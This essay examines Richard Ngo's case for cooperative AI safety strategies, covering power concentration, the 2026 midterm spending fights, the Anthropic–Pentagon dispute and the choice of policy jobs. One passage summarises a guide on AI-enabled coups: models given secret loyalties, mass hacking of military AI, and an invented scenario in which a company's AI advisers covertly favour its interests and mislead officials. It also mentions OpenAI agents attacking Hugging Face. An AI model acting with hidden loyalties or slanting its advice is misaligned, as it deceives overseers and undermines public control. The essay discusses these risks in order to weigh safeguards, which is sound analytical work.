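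Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Will Aldred accepted Ngo's diagnosis but proposed that safety advocates get better at winning power struggles, at least to some degree. Ngo predicted, however, that people who are extremely good at such struggles will soon join in, and a movement of researchers is unlikely to outplay them. Lukas Gloor questioned Ngo's advice to care more about officials' competence than about their views on AI, because he thought that anyone who still dismissed the risk probably lacked some important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said that people who take AI risk seriously tend to lack a different kind, because the habit of taking abstract ideas seriously seldom goes with skill in complex, fast-moving situations.

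A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the essay a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of party conflict in the United States. On this view, unless the country changes its electoral system, campaigners who make AI more prominent will also make it more partisan, no matter how cooperative they are.

### Replies to the Boston talk

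Ngo had told his Boston audience that Elon Musk wanted his company xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and so decentralise control over information. The commenter Isopropylpod replied that Musk was among the people who would gain most from centralisation, and cited news reports that xAI had told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. The company had blamed a new employee. Ngo did not think the reports proved that Musk was responsible. Habryka offered an even bet that, within a year, Musk would openly endorse censoring his own critics or the administration's.

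Ngo basically agreed with Habryka and conceded that he should have separated what a political group says from what it wants. He wrote that a more accurate account of the motive would be to decentralise "until you're in a position where you can centralize power yourself". He added that this was probably a little too cynical, since part of Musk believed in decentralisation on principle, but he expected that part to lose. This concession weakens the talk's argument more than Ngo acknowledged. If the most powerful members of the camp that fears concentration would centralise power themselves when they could, their support for openness is not a reliable check on anyone.

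The talk also attributed the fear of concentrated power mainly to the right. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the American left had spent years attacking large technology companies through antitrust law, which is meant to break up concentrations of private power. Many on the left also distrust the state's security agencies and the firms that supply them. Few of these people worry about AI catastrophe yet, but they might join safety advocates against the AI companies.

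Ngo accepted this about corporate power. He argued that it was harder for political insiders to oppose the growth of the state, and said the government insiders he knew in AI policy were the ones most worried about anarchy. The distinction is useful because antitrust can keep one company from buying the others but cannot restrain a government that runs the only AI project. Still, the left's record shows that people can both want strong regulators and fear concentrated power.

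### Rules that also limit the regulator

A rule can make power more or less concentrated, depending on whom it empowers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Today anyone planning a coup needs many people to go along with it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways in which military AI could remove that obstacle. Developers might train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. A company or a foreign state might give the systems a secret loyalty that outsiders cannot detect. Or an attacker might hack many of them at once.

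The guide proposes fairly specific safeguards against these dangers. Developers can train AI systems to follow the law, and outsiders can test the written rules for a model's behaviour to make sure it would refuse to help with a power grab. Auditors can search models for secret loyalties, and better laboratory security makes them harder to plant. Contracts between laboratories and governments can stop either side from gaining too much influence. Where it is unsafe to give everyone the strongest models, Congress and independent auditors can have access, so that no single body is far ahead of its overseers. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protection make a conspiracy harder to hide.

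Several of these measures would also help against an AI that pursues its own aims, as Ngo's idea of the misaligned coalition predicts. Outside testing and whistleblower channels appear on MIRI's list too. None of these measures requires giving an official a veto over new models, so people who disagree about licensing could all support them.

They do not remove every conflict. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. It also accepts that a single developer might be safer than several rivals, though the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. It considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

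An invented scenario in the guide shows how a central project could go wrong without a coup. The US government merges all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block the company's next merger, the council's models predict economic collapse and the attempt fails. The company's systems have been secretly favouring its interests, but nobody outside has a model good enough to find the evidence. The balance of seats does not prevent this, because the company supplies the information the other members rely on.

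How much central control is justified depends on how far dangerous abilities would spread without it. If defenders can prepare with a year or two of warning, Ngo's fixed delay for open models may be enough, and no official needs a lasting veto. But if one public model could let thousands of people start a pandemic that no defence can stop, a delay only postpones the disaster, and something closer to MIRI's monitoring becomes hard to avoid. Much would then depend on whether courts, legislatures and rival governments could still overrule enforcers who had spent decades monitoring the world's chips and the people who know how to use them.

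## What the disagreement means for choosing policy work

In 2024, Ngo advised informing the public or helping to keep power dispersed, preferring competent decision-makers to sympathetic ones, and not relying on controlling other people. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes the remaining approach as making contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. In the comments, Ngo added a rule of thumb that a policy proposal should be useless in about a fifth of the scenarios its author fears, or leave about a fifth of the work to others, because trying to cover the last fifth provokes disproportionate resistance.

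This advice rules out few employers, since someone could follow it in a government department, a think tank, a campaign group or perhaps an AI company. To choose between them, a job-seeker has to judge whether the work will provoke a backlash, who will hold any powers it creates, and how much the employer will shape their opinions.

### Backlash and the 2026 midterms

Ngo's main example of a backlash is the fight over open source. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began among scattered anonymous X users who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. In 2024 Ngo argued that safety advocates' hostility to open models was a major reason, perhaps the biggest, that e/acc became an organised political force. He wrote that a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. He mentioned e/acc flags bearing a dare to come and take the movement's AI chips, and libertarians he knew whose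 opposition to SB 1047 had pushed them towards e/acc. He called the backlash an own goal and feared that it would lead to a White House hostile to AI regulation.

A commenter replied that the clash would have happened anyway, because people who want the fastest possible progress will fight any rule that slows it. Safety advocates could have avoided the clash only by never proposing such a rule. Ngo answered that people can disagree for a long time before it becomes a political fight, as Silicon Valley did with Democrats for years before organising against them. When asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of any that others could check and was relying on his familiarity with both camps. His explanation of the clash is therefore plausible but unproven.

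Ngo's practical advice does not depend on this disagreement. He told people to ignore open source if they think the danger will come from large laboratories or governments, because restricting it would do little to protect them and would make many enemies. He also expected the public, governments and even the laboratories to want regulation within a few years, unless safety advocates made the idea toxic first.

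The later LessWrong reviewer, who thought any prominent issue in the United States becomes partisan, would say that careful wording could not have helped much. Events up to late 2026 only partly fit that view, because AI has become prominent but the parties have not taken fixed sides. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models, has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won in November have little consensus on AI and may split over it. The parties may still sort themselves out once Congress votes on a major bill.

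The midterm elections also tested the organised opposition. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, by Hashim and Irwin (2026), describes the super PAC's aim as discouraging AI regulation. Its donors had commercial reasons to oppose regulation whatever safety advocates said about open source, which supports the commenter's view more than Ngo's.

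Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly, lost his primary for Congress. Leading the Future and its rival Public First, the two leading AI networks, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He said afterwards that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network had $34 million in hand. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry groups' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

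| | Industry groups | Safety and populist groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spending recorded by 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Results | Leading the Future lost the South Carolina Senate race, its only competitive contest in the general election | All 11 candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost |

The spending figures and the count of 11 come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The South Carolina result comes from *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026).

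A perfect election record proves less than it seems to, because a group can back likely winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC raised its average this way. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The safety groups' results deserve the same scrutiny, especially in a year when Democrats won by historic margins. It is also unclear how much AI affected votes. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more people cited other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, found that fewer than 0.5 percent of people named AI or data centres when a pre-election poll let them name any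 issue as their most important.

For now, the public is angry mainly at AI companies and their data centres. That fits Ngo's claim that society resists power-seeking, and it makes work on regulation less likely to provoke a popular revolt than he feared in 2024. But many of the angry voters worry about electricity bills rather than catastrophe. Safety groups that outspend the industry are also seeking power in Ngo's sense, and some of the anger could shift to them.

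### Who would hold the new powers

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong frontier licensing bill early in 2027, which would require testing and official approval of the most powerful models. Donald Trump would have to sign it, and anyone who helps draft it knows that his administration would be the first to use the new powers. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and Irwin note that at its first meeting the Force assigned the design of incident reports to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the government's side in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

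That dispute began early in 2026 over what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Officials replied that they planned neither and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. They threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry. They also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

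Anthropic refused. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department went ahead with the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

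In an essay that March, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted that the department could refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, but objected to it trying to ruin the company. He warned safety advocates that the laws they wanted relied on vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", which a leader who wants obedient AI could stretch to cover a model that refuses orders or criticises the government. He argued that a regulator created to prevent disasters would give such a leader a better weapon than the ones used against Anthropic.

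The dispute supports Patel's fear about officials' motives, since they did try to punish a company for limiting how they could use its models. It gives less support to the idea that not passing safety laws would prevent this. The government had no AI licensing law to use against Anthropic and relied on general national security powers instead. A careful statute might give officials less discretion. SB 1047, for instance, would have left the decision to stop a release to a judge, although its list of critical harms ends with the kind of catch-all phrase Patel worries about.

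Junior staff often help to decide details such as how precisely a bill defines harm, whether an official or a court can stop a model, how quickly a company can appeal and when the power expires. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. An emergency power has to work before a full hearing can take place, so its safeguards, such as automatic expiry and rapid court review, must come afterwards. A drafter could test each clause by imagining how the official they trust least would use it.

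### The employer's hold on judgement

Ngo's 2024 essay dealt mainly with the power that safety advocates gain for themselves. By 2026 his main target was the power that AI companies have over them. *What just happened?* uses "pessimization" for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had meant to advance safety faster than AI's abilities. Ngo argues that many of them instead advanced AI's abilities faster than safety.

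His evidence is a history of particular projects. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the technique helped make ChatGPT useful to the public. ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a project to let models browse the internet that researchers had justified partly as a way to make the models more honest. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper presented building a capable assistant as a way to study alignment.

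Ngo thinks arguments about an "overhang" made this easy. Researchers worried that one ingredient of AI progress would lag behind and later catch up suddenly, so they concluded that it was safer to use up the slack now. Different people applied this reasoning to algorithms, investment and public awareness, and each assumed that some other bottleneck would keep overall progress slow. Sam Altman told colleagues that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of chips. Ngo says he only fully grasped that Altman was lying about his motives when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

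Overhang arguments are a case of "jumping down the slippery slope", Ngo's phrase for hastening an outcome because it seems inevitable. He extends the criticism to policy, where he expects some strategies to repeat old mistakes, including trying to convince the US government to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) much more seriously. He left the full argument for a later post, but his complaint about "Situational Awareness" suggests his reason is that officials who come to believe AI will decide military supremacy may want to build it faster.

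That would count against many policy jobs, since briefing officials is a large part of the work. The evidence so far is mixed. The Super Intelligence Force began by commissioning a report on the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, which does not amount to calling for a race. But the administration put the force under its top intelligence official, and the force may come to treat AI mainly as a contest with foreign powers.

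When Ngo resigned from Constellation in September 2026, he applied the same argument to Paul Christiano. He called Christiano a brilliant researcher and far more morally serious than OpenAI's executives, but said he had found no public criticism of the company from Christiano's earlier years there. He thought Christiano's presence on the board would mainly help OpenAI deflect outside criticism, unless Christiano committed to openness and showed he was willing to lose the post for it. The announcement came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Ngo also recalled that when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they feared losing their own influence.

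Ngo does not oppose every position of power. He objects to people who gain power under false pretences or without the integrity to match it. His standards for choosing work are demanding:

- Choose as though many other people will make the same choice, which weakens the excuse that one more employee makes no difference.
- Say publicly which beliefs the decision depends on, and admit it if they turn out to be wrong.
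- Be willing, at times, to give up money, prestige or influence.

Critics reply that if safety researchers had stayed away, less cautious people might have built the same systems a little later, and there might be no leading company that worries about losing control of AI. They also suggest that advancing AI was easier than making it safe, so no available strategy would have produced a much better balance. Ngo says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. He argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they promised should not have great power, and nor should communities that let them. These replies do not address that claim, but they still matter to a job-seeker, who has to care about results as well as trustworthiness.

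Another reply, from a researcher commenting on *What just happened?*, concerns incentives. The commenter described a group that in early 2023 chose not to publish or pursue several ideas for making language models more capable, and said that it got no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money. The commenter added that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, became well known partly because he had first joined OpenAI, and that Ngo's years at AI labs helped him gain readers. Ngo answered that he was trying to influence a few potential leaders, who could make such choices easier for others. That approach may be realistic for a well-known researcher, but it does little to help a graduate who needs a salary.

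"Pragmatisation is the Way Forward", a response posted on 1 September 2026, argues for working with money and power instead of avoiding them. The midterms give this position some support, because safety groups could not have matched the industry's spending without rich donors. But Ngo's point about dependence still applies, since a group that relies on a few donors is afraid to offend them.

### Four kinds of job

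Neither side has published a ranking of jobs, but their arguments suggest how each would judge the main options.

| Work | Ngo's likely view | Likely view of supporters of strong central controls |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting rules in government | Worthwhile if the rules bind officials as well as companies | Essential, because only a state can stop a developer that refuses |
| Advocacy for a pause | Brave, but often careless about who would gain power | The most urgent task while a halt is still possible |
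| Designing checks on the state's use of AI | Closest to his own advice | Useful, but no protection against a dangerous training run |
| Policy work inside a laboratory | Suspect unless the employee will criticise the company openly | Disputed between those who want laboratories to stop and those who want the most responsible one to lead |

Much of the disagreement about government work concerns timing. Irwin and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic has doubled in a year. If AI systems may soon train their own successors, a supporter of central controls would rather have a crude emergency power in 2027 than a well-balanced institution in 2032. Ngo tells readers to panic less about short timelines, partly because he thinks panic damages their judgement. Hashim and colleagues also reject the view, which they attribute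 to some safety advocates, that it is too late for policy. Someone who joins a legislature's staff now could work on both the need for speed and the risk of concentrated power by drafting an emergency power that lapses unless elected representatives renew it.

Ngo is more enthusiastic about the campaign to pause AI than about the rest of the alignment field, because the campaigners are willing to confront AI companies. But he doubts that they can reliably tell which of their strategies lead towards "dictator-level concentration of power". In its draft treaty, MIRI tries to address that concern through shared control and narrow authority. A campaigner who wants to satisfy both sides would therefore spend some time working out how a halt would end and who could overrule its enforcers, even though such details attract few supporters.

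Designing checks on the state has the fewest opponents, and the Anthropic dispute shows what the work might involve. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in that dispute depended on one company's contract, and the government could look for another supplier. A statute could apply the same limits to every supplier and agency. The safeguards against AI-enabled coups, such as audits for secret loyalties, need similar work from lawyers, engineers and military specialists. A supporter of MIRI would still object that none of this stops a company from building a system that nobody can control.

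A job inside a laboratory gives the closest view of what needs regulating and probably puts the most pressure on an employee's judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, while OpenAI said the reason was a breach of trust over sensitive information. Ngo prefers open resignation to quiet dissent, because outsiders can verify that someone has left but cannot easily verify that someone who stays on a very large salary is resisting from within. People who think a careful company should lead the field would answer that if all the dissenters leave, those who remain will write its policies. An applicant can at least check beforehand whether the contract allows public criticism, and save enough money to be able to leave.
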